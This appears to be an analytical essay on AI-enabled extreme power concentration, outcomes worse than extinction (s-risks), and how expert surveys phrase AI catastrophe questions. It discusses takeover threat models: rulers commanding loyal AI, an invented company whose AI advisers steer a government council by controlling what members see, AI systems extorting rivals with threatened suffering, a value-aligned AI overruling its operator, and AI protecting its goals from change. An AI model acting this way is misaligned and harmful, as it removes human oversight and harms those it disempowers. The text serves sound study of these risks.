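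Value alignment seems safer than obedience because an AI with decent values would refuse to help people seize power. But somebody has to choose the values, and an AI that can overrule its operator on moral grounds is harder to correct if its morals are wrong. Borretti expects a value-aligned superintelligence to begin by preventing anyone else from building a rival, watching everyone constantly and destroying the specialised chips, which would leave one AI ruling everyone. Borretti is too sure of this, because the people who write the AI's values could choose ones that forbid such surveillance.

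Developers can try to build an AI that obeys its operator within limits, follows the law and refuses to help anyone seize power. Some companies have adopted such rules. The limits work against customers, who can't change the model. They work much less well against the company's own leadership, which can retrain the model, or against a government that can change the law the model follows. So the rules work best where several people have to agree to change them.

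### When concentration counts as extreme

"Power concentration" could describe anything from a supermarket merger to a world dictatorship, so Stead and Hobbs try to define where the extreme cases begin. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". They define it as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. By this standard, a popular prime minister whose bills always pass may have less power than it seems, because nobody has tested whether the bills would pass if people objected.

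By their definition, a concentration of power is extreme if it meets three conditions. AI must have enabled one actor or a small group to acquire the power. That actor or group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people. And the arrangement must become entrenched, so that it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

| Case | AI supplied the power | Majority severely disempowered | Entrenched |
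|---|---|---|---|
| A junta takes a country with ordinary troops | No | In that country | Usually not |
| One company sells most of the world's AI chips | Yes | No | No |
| A president uses AI-run forces to cancel elections in one country | Yes | In that country | Perhaps, though rival states remain |
| The seizure scenario | Yes | Yes | Yes, by assumption |

None of the conditions involves deaths, money or lawbreaking, so a ruler who took over through valid orders and harmed nobody physically would still qualify. The definition also covers economic, military and "epistemic" power, meaning control over what people know and believe. The definition leaves unclear whether the majority is of one country's people or of the world's. Stead and Hobbs elsewhere describe disempowerment as global. If they mean a majority of the world's people, a permanent AI dictatorship over a hundred million people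 would not count as extreme.

80,000 Hours uses a similar threshold, a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. No institution makes all those decisions today, so even a successful coup in the most powerful country would only be a step towards that threshold.

### How a regime could outlast its ruler

Entrenchment separates this scenario from the many dictatorships that people have eventually got rid of. Dictators die, and before then their generals or security chiefs may turn on them. Workers may strike and soldiers may refuse to shoot. A foreign power may invade, or do so much better that the regime loses confidence.

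Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken each of these checks. A ruler who can give orders directly to loyal AI systems no longer depends on a ruling coalition, and people whose labour nobody needs can't gain leverage by refusing to work. A growing lead in AI could stop foreign rivals from catching up. AI systems could also keep applying the ruler's values after the ruler dies, and society might by then depend too heavily on them to switch them off.

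The argument is stronger for the first two checks, generals and workers, than for foreign rivals and death. A ruler who has automated the army and the economy no longer depends on generals or workers. Foreign rivals remain until one state dominates the whole world, which is much harder to achieve. A dictator who wants the regime to continue unchanged after death also has to bind the heirs, who can presumably give the machines new instructions once they inherit control. Rule by a series of quarrelling heirs would still be bad for everyone else, but it would be less permanent than "lock-in" suggests.

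### How likely this is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. A writer using the name nonplus published the piece in November 2026, and Forethought's newsletter also carried it.

More than half of the risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes in which company leaders act without a government add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it. On these numbers, the state is a bigger worry than a company that secretly outwits it. This is a problem for California's law,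 which excludes lawful federal activity.

The two assumptions matter a great deal. Let $K$ be control by fewer than 25 people, $S$ the arrival of superintelligence this century, and $A$ the solution of alignment. Then

$$P(K) = P(K \mid S \cap A)\,P(S \cap A) + P(K \mid (S \cap A)^c)\,P((S \cap A)^c)$$

The 23% still has to be multiplied by $P(S \cap A)$ to get the first term. A reader who gives superintelligence an 80% chance, and alignment a 50% chance if superintelligence arrives, should put $P(S \cap A)$ at 0.4, which makes the first term about 9%. The second term is not zero, because AI short of superintelligence might be enough for a coup, but nonplus's estimate does not cover that term.

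The figures come from gut judgement, partly directly and partly through a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut judgements. Breaking a question into steps can expose a forgotten step, but it doesn't add data, and small changes in the inputs can greatly change the result. Suppose a plotter's route has four obstacles, and the plotter has the same chance of getting past each one.

| Chance of getting past each obstacle | Chance of getting past all four |
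|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 24% |

Few people could say whether their hunch about such an obstacle was 50% or 70%, but the choice between them changes the final estimate fourfold, so nonplus gives wide ranges. The cut-off at 25 people is also somewhat arbitrary, because a ruling committee of 30 would fall outside it but be no easier to vote out.

The 23% is reasonable evidence that someone who has thought through the routes in detail doesn't find the risk negligible, but it shouldn't go into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate. The comparison between the routes is more useful than the total, because it rests on a reason that others can check. If AI companies become able to hide their best systems from their governments, or if governments come to depend on one company, the 8% estimate for company leaders is too low.

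### Whether existing powers are the real problem, or the solution

Some critics of AI extinction fears find the threat from people much more believable. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, goes further and blames the super-rich, who Cook says have already wrecked the planet in pursuit of power and profit and now have a new tool. If Cook is right, the remedy is to fight the existing concentration of wealth and power, and a special category of AI catastrophe might distract from that.

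Power is already heavily concentrated in some ways. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections, and more than 800 million living on less than $3 a day. But economic power is still spread fairly widely, since no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. The reply to Cook is that people can still recover from today's inequality by using leverage that AI might remove. In practice the two camps agree on a good deal. nonplus's largest routes begin with sitting heads of government and large companies, and breaking up a monopoly would help against both problems. But ordinary campaigns against inequality would not lead anyone to check a military AI system for secret loyalties.

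Some writers are more hopeful. They expect presidents, generals, billionaires and voters to prevent a seizure of power, since all of them stand to lose if someone else takes everything, and they will resist if they can tell what is going on. The first possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished note on what might follow the first human-level AI, is that not much happens, as progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. Steckler is writing about rogue AI, but a company executive with no army would face many of the same difficulties.

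Simple arithmetic supports the optimists on one route, in which a company grows until it dwarfs everyone else. If a company with share $s$ of world output grows at a yearly rate $g$ while everyone else grows at $r$, the number of years until it has 99% is

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(99 \times \frac{1-s}{s}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1+r}\right)}$$

A company that started with 1% of the world economy, a larger share than any company has now, and grew by 50% a year while the rest grew by 3% would need about 12 years to reach half of world output and 24 years to reach 99%. Even if it doubled every year, it would need about 14 years to reach 99%. During that time, rivals and governments could copy its technology, tax it or nationalise it. The company would have to keep its monopoly throughout, and the rest of the world would have to keep growing slowly despite trading with an increasingly rich company.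 An intelligence explosion could shorten these times, but how much depends on the strength of the feedback, which is disputed.

Resistance from existing powers is a much weaker safeguard when one of them is seizing power. A president already commands the army, so Steckler's point about the difficulty of acquiring force mostly doesn't apply. If the president's partner is the leading AI company, the government that should have stopped the company is helping it. Courts, legislatures and elections would have to prevent the seizure, and Hadshar doubts that institutions which developed over centuries at human speed will automatically keep up with AI. In a podcast interview, Hadshar suggested that an elite might bypass these institutions without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy, with elections still held on schedule but deciding very little.

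### Whether misaligned AI should come first

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about misaligned AI. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. To anyone who accepts this, worrying about which human will rule looks premature, because they expect no human to survive.

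The formula above shows that much of the disagreement depends on how likely alignment is to be solved. Assuming superintelligence arrives, someone who gives alignment a 5% chance of being solved should put about 1% on nonplus's kind of takeover, and someone who gives it 90% should put about 21% on it. The first person is right to work on alignment, but success would move the world towards the situation in which obedient AI is most dangerous, so somebody should be preparing for that.

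Others doubt that the two dangers are worth separating. One complaint in *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about Hadshar's profile, is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power, so nobody could tell the two dangers apart at the time. Another is that who wins hardly matters, because most of the future's value is lost either way. Both complaints have some force, but the distinction still matters for prevention, since testing whether an AI obeys its operator does nothing to stop an operator who wants a coup.

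A human ruler might also be better than a misaligned AI, or at least better than most dictators. 80,000 Hours considers several reasons for hope but finds none very convincing. AI might make everyone rich. Dictators torture dissidents partly because they fear losing power, so one who could not lose it would have less reason to torture them. Someone might have seized power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race. But the people most willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers would face no consequences if they stopped caring about everyone else. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and the ideology that drove much of the killing would have remained even if their power had been completely secure. Even a kind ruler could make one generation's moral blind spots permanent.

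### How protection against rogue AI can concentrate power

Some people who take these risks seriously still think some centralisation is necessary. A single developer with no competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, which is one of the main fears about an AI race. If only one actor had dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it harder to use AI to make biological weapons. If one country had all the power, there would be no great-power war. These are real benefits, but the same measures also give fewer people control of the most powerful technology.

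| Measure | Danger it reduces | Whose power it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Merging AI projects into one | Developers cutting corners to win a race | Whoever runs the merged project |
| Keeping the best models from the public | Terrorists making weapons | Insiders who still have access |
| Secrecy about what models can do | Rivals copying dangerous methods | Insiders, since nobody outside can check on them |
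| Government supervision of companies | Company leaders seizing power | Officials, who may seize it themselves |

In a scenario invented by 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI sets off an intelligence explosion in 2029, with Chinese competitors a few months behind. The US government, afraid of losing its lead, merges all American AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president later tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and China pulling ahead, and the president gives up. By 2035 Apex's executives could take over openly but don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and control what the other members see.

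The merger was a reasonable response to a real fear, but it was a mistake to let one company supply all the advice. If rival firms had provided separate models, or if Congress had its own equally good AI, somebody might have noticed that the warnings always favoured Apex. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and auditors, when general release would be too dangerous. This still denies terrorists access and gives a coup leader more people to get past, but it also gives thieves more places to break into.

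Other measures help against both dangers. An audit for hidden goals in a model can find them whether a person put them there or they arose by accident. Tight internal security makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model and for insiders to tamper with it, provided it binds the chief executive as well as junior staff. Whistleblower protections help expose anything insiders would prefer to hide.

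Well-meant efforts to spread power can backfire. Publishing detailed routes to a coup may inspire someone to attempt one, and if everyone believes everyone else is plotting, some may try to seize power first. This is partly why 80,000 Hours advises most people to bear the problem in mind rather than work on it directly, even though it ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

An international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, which Borretti favours, would avoid part of the dilemma. Inspectors would need some authority over chips and data centres, and governments could abuse it. But while the ban held, neither the inspectors nor their governments would have a superintelligent workforce, so they would still need other people's cooperation, as rulers always have. The agreement would have to bind rival governments that distrust one another, and each would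 have to let the others inspect its most sensitive facilities.

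## Outcomes worse than extinction

People under a permanent dictatorship, or in a society that AI runs without them, could still have lives worth living. A small group of researchers worries more about futures worse than extinction. *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) argued that settling space would probably increase the total amount of suffering, and that altruists should therefore try to make such a future good if it happens rather than make sure that it happens. Later writers have tried to make this worry a category separate from existential risk.

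### What counts as an s-risk

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how to prevent such events, published the paper. "Significant" is relative to the future suffering that one expects and that people could influence, so the threshold is higher for people who are more pessimistic. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) instead sets a fixed threshold of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Farmers slaughter around 70 billion land animals a year, many of them after miserable lives, but *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) does not count this as an s-risk, because an s-risk must exceed current suffering by several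 orders of magnitude.

An s-risk by these definitions need not be worse than extinction. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. That is an enormous number of victims, but the happy beings outnumber them ten billion to one. Most people would presumably prefer this future to an empty universe, and it fulfils nearly all of humanity's potential, so it is an s-risk without being an existential risk. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, gives an example of each combination:

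| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| Not an existential risk | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

Suffering subroutines are parts of a computer system that can themselves feel something like pain, and a flourishing civilisation might find them useful. Someone who thinks that only a future free of severe suffering fulfils humanity's potential would fill in the table differently because, as Baumann points out, every s-risk is also an existential risk on that view.

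Sotala and Gloor distinguish degrees of badness with a deliberately simple sum, counting a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0. If 12 billion unhappy people and 10 billion happy ones are alive at the same time, the total is −2 billion, so the world at that moment is worse than an empty one. If later centuries bring a trillion happy lives, the total over all lives that will ever exist becomes positive, and some people would accept the bad period for the sake of those later lives. If that total stays negative, Sotala and Gloor call the outcome "pan-generational", and this is the clearest case of a future worse than extinction. The sum doesn't measure how happy or unhappy each life is, so a lifetime of torture counts as −1, the same as a lifetime of gloom.

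### How such a future could come about

Of the outcomes worse than extinction, suffering that nobody wants has the best precedent. Factory farming spread because it was the cheapest way to produce meat, although most of its customers would rather the animals did not suffer. An introduction to s-risks by Baumann (2017) concludes that technological capacity and indifference are enough to cause suffering on a large scale. A future economy might treat digital minds the same way. Animals evolved to learn from pain, and an AI that builds workers might find pain an efficient way to teach them too.

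Sotala and Gloor add that such an AI might have little use for its workers' happiness. Joy encourages play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and friendships, and a central planner may not want its workers to have such resources of their own. An AI might also try to understand human psychology by simulating people in enough detail that they are conscious, and then delete them, which Bostrom calls "mind crime".

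An AI that cares about happiness might still cause suffering. Bostrom has estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second that settling space is delayed. An AI that believed this figure and wanted as much happiness as possible might send out robots that suffer if designing ones that don't would take longer.

Sotala and Gloor discuss a hopeful reply, that people are lazy rather than evil. If growing meat from cells becomes cheaper than raising animals, factory farms will close without anyone becoming kinder. This reply works where the painless method is also the cheapest, which isn't guaranteed. A bigger unknown is whether software can suffer. If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI might create vast numbers of victims by accident, but such accidents would be much rarer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

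A second route begins with an attempt to give AI human values that almost succeeds. An AI with an arbitrary goal has no particular interest in suffering, but one that has learned in detail what people love and fear knows enough to hurt them, and a small error could reverse its aims. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, cites a harmless example from 2019, when OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly and a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. A partial error could also lead to suffering. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such values might consider a great deal of pain acceptable.

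Conflict between AI systems is a third route to such outcomes, and compassion can be a weakness in it. Suppose two powerful AI systems are competing for resources and only one cares about suffering. The other can threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless it gets its way. If the compassionate system refuses, the other may carry out the threat to make its next threat believable. The suffering would then happen even though neither system wanted it for its own sake and both would have preferred a deal.

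One proposed defence is to give the compassionate system a "surrogate goal", making it care just as much about something worthless, such as preserving a particular string of digits. An extortionist could then gain as much by threatening the digits, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. The defence only works if the extortionist believes that the system really cares about the digits, and convincing it may be hard. Much of the field now focuses on this kind of problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes the center's research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems.

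A cruel person might gain lasting power. 80,000 Hours hopes that a secure dictator would torture fewer dissidents, but a ruler who enjoys cruelty or thinks his enemies deserve it would still have a reason to torture them. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to occur alongside narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so sadists may be unusually good at getting power. The desire for revenge is much more common than sadism, and technology might let a vengeful regime keep its prisoners alive indefinitely. Cruelty could also happen on a large scale without a single ruler. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the creators of the first superintelligence give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some of the eight billion owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

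Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, points out that nearly all these routes require the ability to create vast numbers of new beings. A sadist who rules eight billion people can do terrible harm, but far less than one who can also create trillions more.

### Why a scale cannot stop at extinction

Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks includes a "hellish" level of severity, one step beyond "terminal", but gives no example of it. Sotala and Gloor fill this gap by comparing civilisations to individuals. If a person can suffer a fate worse than death, they reason, a civilisation might suffer one worse than extinction. In one survey, most of the seriously ill hospital patients said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to leave their bed would be worse than death. Some people in such conditions choose euthanasia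 where the law allows it.

The comparison is reasonable but imperfect. A patient can judge their own life, but a civilisation contains many lives, some of them probably good. Outsiders may also be too quick to decide that other people's lives are not worth living. Sotala and Gloor mention a study of slum dwellers in Calcutta, who were more satisfied with their lives than their conditions would suggest. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son and her marriage. So a poor and unfree world is not automatically worse than extinction, and the clear cases involve extreme and inescapable pain.

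Some taxonomies of AI risk use a severity scale that ends at extinction, which leaves no place for worse outcomes. Such a scale can only rank a world of endless torture as equal to extinction, or as less severe because people survive. Even Ord's unrecoverable dystopia has "little or no value", which places it near zero. A scale based on deaths is less suitable still, because a regime that keeps its victims alive to hurt them causes very few deaths. Neither California's definition of catastrophic risk nor the UK government's two priorities for the Bletchley Park summit mention suffering on a vast scale.

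Ignoring outcomes worse than extinction can also undermine an argument about what to do. Bostrom rejected the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. He argued that if extinction is the worst case whatever anyone does, the rule implies that people should start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Sotala and Gloor reply that extinction is not the worst case, so the rule implies that people should prevent the worst suffering instead. They are right about the worst case, but the rule still seems a poor guide. It ignores probabilities, so if no action can make such suffering impossible, every action again has the same worst case.

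### An example with invented numbers

Expected value weights each outcome's score by its probability. Suppose only three futures are possible: flourishing, with a probability of 70% and a score of +100; extinction, with a probability of 28% and a score of 0; and vast, lasting suffering, with a probability of 2% and a score of $s$. A donor can fund one of two projects.

The first project cuts the chance of extinction by 3.6 percentage points. Flourishing is 35 times as likely as vast suffering, so if the project changes nothing else, 3.5 of those points go to flourishing and 0.1 to suffering. The second project is a fail-safe that shuts an AI down when its values turn out badly wrong. It moves half a percentage point from vast suffering to extinction. Their gains in expected value are

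$$G_1 = 0.035 \times 100 + 0.001\,s \qquad\qquad G_2 = -0.005\,s$$

| Score for vast suffering ($s$) | Gain from preventing extinction | Gain from the fail-safe |
|---|---|---|
| +10, because people survive | 3.51 | −0.05 |
| 0, the same as extinction | 3.5 | 0 |
| −100 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| −1,000 | 2.5 | 5 |
| −10,000 | −6.5 | 50 |

The fail-safe has no value on a scale where extinction is the worst possible score, and it counts as harmful on a scale that gives credit for survivors. It becomes a better project than preventing extinction once vast suffering scores below about −583. Below −3,500, preventing extinction makes the expected future worse, because each extra chance of survival brings too much risk of vast suffering. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, some of which are terrible.

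The last row does not justify letting everyone die, because a score of zero for extinction leaves out the harm to the people it would kill. Althaus and Gloor also recommend cooperating closely with people who work to prevent extinction, partly because other people's values deserve respect and partly because both groups can get more of what they want by cooperating. Many projects, such as preventing a war between great powers, would probably reduce the risks of both extinction and worse outcomes.

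### Whether happiness can outweigh suffering

People who agree on every probability in the example can still disagree about $s$. Classical utilitarians give suffering and happiness equal weight, so if both futures have the same population and the suffering is as intense as the happiness, they would score vast suffering at −100 and prioritize preventing extinction. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would choose the fail-safe at almost any probability. On a view with Epicurean and Buddhist roots, happiness is valuable only as the absence of suffering, so the flourishing future scores at most zero and preventing extinction gains nothing.

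Baumann's FAQ separates the moral disagreement from the factual one by using two ratios. The first is how much suffering a person expects relative to happiness, and the second is how much a unit of suffering matters to that person relative to a unit of happiness. If the product of the two is greater than 1, the expected future is bad on balance by that person's values. In the FAQ's example with equal populations, the first ratio is 2 to 70, so a person would have to weight suffering more than 35 times as heavily as happiness to think the future bad.

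Some effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor find this badly overconfident, given how technology has affected animals so far. But they accept that happiness will probably outweigh suffering if the two count equally, perhaps by a lot. The case for putting s-risks first therefore depends heavily on giving suffering extra weight, or on s-risks being much easier to reduce.

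Knutsson objects to justifying the risk of a bad future by adding up the benefits of a good one. Suppose a driver speeds through town to get an injured passenger to hospital, slightly endangering pedestrians. Most people would approve if this saved the passenger from chronic pain, but not if the driver took the same risk to make somebody's pleasant afternoon more pleasant. Knutsson thinks creating huge future populations is like the second case. The happy people in a good future would mostly be different people from the victims in a bad one, so the victims would not be compensated, and they never agreed to the risk.

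This is a serious objection to simply adding victims' suffering into a total, but it applies to much more than space settlement. Every birth imposes some risk of terrible suffering on someone who cannot consent, often partly for the parents' benefit. Knutsson accepts much of this and describes not creating beings as "an exceptionally effective way" to spare them disaster. Anyone who thinks ordinary parents do nothing wrong has to weaken the principle behind the objection, and it is then unclear how strongly that principle still counts against a large and mostly happy future.

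The dispute is mainly about priorities. Even a classical utilitarian who would rather work on preventing extinction has to assign negative value to some outcomes to explain why an empty universe is better than one full of torture.

### Guesses about probability

Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability. In its short profile *'S-risks'*, 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. Part of this disagreement comes from the definitions. 80,000 Hours also thinks the future could well contain far more suffering than Earth has seen so far, simply because it might contain far more individuals. Such a future would meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk even if most lives were good.

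The usual argument against dismissing s-risks is that they could happen in many unrelated ways. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.5% each give

$$1 - 0.995^{10} \approx 4.9\%$$

People tend to underestimate totals like this. But the total depends on the 0.5%, which nobody has measured, and a writer can always raise it by thinking of another route. The routes are also not independent, since a society careful enough to block one would probably block several. DiGiovanni acknowledges two general reasons to expect a low figure: there is no direct evidence of such outcomes, and most agents want something other than suffering.

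This uncertainty greatly affects the example above. If the probability of vast suffering is 0.2% instead of 2%, and the fail-safe still removes a quarter of it, the fail-safe becomes the better project only when $s$ is below about −5,800. A tenfold error in a guess about the distant future therefore requires a tenfold change in the moral score. When the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous, this reasoning starts to resemble Pascal's wager, in which a minute chance of an infinite reward is supposed to outweigh every other consideration. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) admits that the line between the two is fine, and favours a moderate focus on worst cases over an exclusive one. A moderate focus seems about right, because the risk has plausible mechanisms but no track record.

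### Whether anyone can reduce the risk

Most influences on the distant future fade or get lost among the decisions of later generations, so even someone who takes s-risks seriously might doubt that anything done today will affect them. DiGiovanni answers that some near-term events could cause lock-in, such as the creation of an AI that protects its own goals from change. Influencing which state gets locked in requires foresight over decades rather than millions of years, but it still requires knowing which states are more likely to lead to suffering on a vast scale.

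Avoiding the worst outcomes may also be easier than achieving the best ones, because a good future needs many things to go right together, while a fail-safe only has to prevent a disaster. But several obvious remedies could backfire. Teaching people to care about digital minds might lead them to create many more of them, some with miserable lives. If the fail-safe gives an AI the simple goal of reducing suffering, a rival could create suffering to blackmail the AI.

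Opinion about alignment has also become more cautious. Sotala and Gloor recommended general alignment work in 2017 because most people don't want vast suffering. In 2023, DiGiovanni doubted that such work reliably reduces s-risks, since it could help cruel people control AI or produce nearly aligned AI, which might cause more suffering than completely misaligned AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* included research on when and how interventions "robustly reduce s-risk", which suggests that specialists don't consider the question settled.

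The subject may also put people off. Baumann concedes that preventing s-risks is "not an inspiring vision", and suffering computer programs on distant planets will strike many people as science fiction. Althaus and Gloor suspect that people avoid thinking about horrors and then mistake their reluctance for evidence that the horrors are unlikely. They may be right, but people who spend their careers imagining the worst can become biased in the other direction. Advocates could start with torture under a permanent dictatorship, which most people already understand without a theory of machine consciousness. This would reach more people but could neglect the animals and digital minds that Baumann considers most likely to be overlooked.

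In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. As of 2026, its website lists s-risks among "emerging priorities", separately from core problems such as loss of control and extreme power concentration.

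## What surveys find when disempowerment is in the question

The best-known estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Its most quoted question combines human extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers cover some outcomes that a death count leaves out but don't give a separate probability for them.

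### How the combined question came about

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. Respondents may have had disasters less severe than extinction in mind, so AI Impacts added two questions in 2022 to check, according to its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*

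Both new questions asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in one version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the other. Each respondent got at most one of the two, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 people responded, or 17% of those contacted, and that all respondents had published at one of two leading conferences.

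The next round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), widened the pool to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses. It also added a version of the broad question with a time limit.

| Version | Year | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
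| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which makes it less likely that worried researchers were keener to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when the FAQ appeared.

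### A part that came out larger than the whole

Picture a large circle containing every future in which AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment. A smaller circle inside it contains the futures in which this happens because people could not control AI. The space between the two circles holds everything else, such as a terrorist using AI to design a plague that kills everyone. If $A$ is the large circle and $L$ the small one, then

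$$P(A) = P(L) + P(A \cap L^c) \geq P(L)$$

Anyone who gives the small circle a 10% probability has to give the large one at least 10%. Yet in both surveys the median was 10% for the small circle and 5% for the large one. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual was inconsistent. But the two groups were random samples of the same population of researchers, so if all of them reasoned consistently, the median for the large circle should be lower only by chance.

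AI Impacts suggested chance as one explanation in 2022. The published figures allow a rough test, which divides the difference between the two means by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{m_L - m_A}{\sqrt{s_L^2/n_L + s_A^2/n_A}}$$

Here $m$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of respondents. For 2022 this gives about 1.75, and chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. For 2023, with many more respondents, it gives about 2.7, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Chance was therefore a reasonable explanation in 2022, but the 2023 data make it a poor one.

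But the medians exaggerate the gap. People asked for a small probability tend to write 5% or 10% and rarely 7%, so a median can jump from one to the other if a few people answer differently. In 2023, 51.4% of the 661 people who got the question about control answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. The means differ by only about a fifth, so it would be wrong to conclude that researchers think the narrower event is twice as likely.

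If the difference is real, it may come from the representativeness heuristic, which AI Impacts also suggested in 2022. This means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely a deadly flood was somewhere in North America, and another how likely a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was. The second group gave higher estimates, although any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. The question about control may raise estimates in the same way, because it includes a story while the broad question leaves respondents to think of their own. The version with a time limit fits this explanation. It also narrows the event but adds no story, and its mean was lower than that of the broad question, as it should be.

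The question's wording may also be part of the explanation. Someone asked about the probability of "human inability to control" AI "causing" extinction could assume the inability and estimate only how likely it is to end in extinction. That probability could easily be larger than the probability of the whole sequence. The published figures are compatible with both explanations.

Other results in the same survey are just as sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. They also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events, such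 as being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this undermines the 5%, since somebody who meant one in a million would presumably have typed 0% or 1%. That is a fair reply, but it supports only the rough size of the estimate.

### What the combined answer hides

Let $E$ be extinction, and let $D$ be severe and permanent disempowerment with survivors. They cannot both be the final outcome, so the answer to the combined question is

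$$P(E \cup D) = P(E) + P(D)$$

One researcher might put 4.9% on extinction and 0.1% on disempowerment, and another might do the reverse. Both would answer 5% when asked about the two outcomes together. Nobody's estimate for either outcome alone can consistently be higher than their combined answer, so the median for each is at most 5%, and either could be close to zero.

Journalists mostly reported the combined figure for extinction or disempowerment as an estimate of extinction risk, though it is only an upper bound on that risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Specialists do this too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that definitions of "doom" vary, but reports the 14.4% mean as "extinction risk". Even Grace and colleagues present these results under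 the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" Grace (2022), the post announcing the first results, used "x-risk" for one question and "human extinction" for the other, and a reader pointed out that both described the same outcome.

Grace has since acknowledged in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. The FAQ cites some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. It also gives the reason for the broader wording, which is that the surveyors cared about any outcome that was effectively the end of humanity. Grace thinks the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes, but it matters a good deal for choosing a legal definition. If most of the 5% is disempowerment, a law that counts only deaths would leave out most of what these researchers fear.

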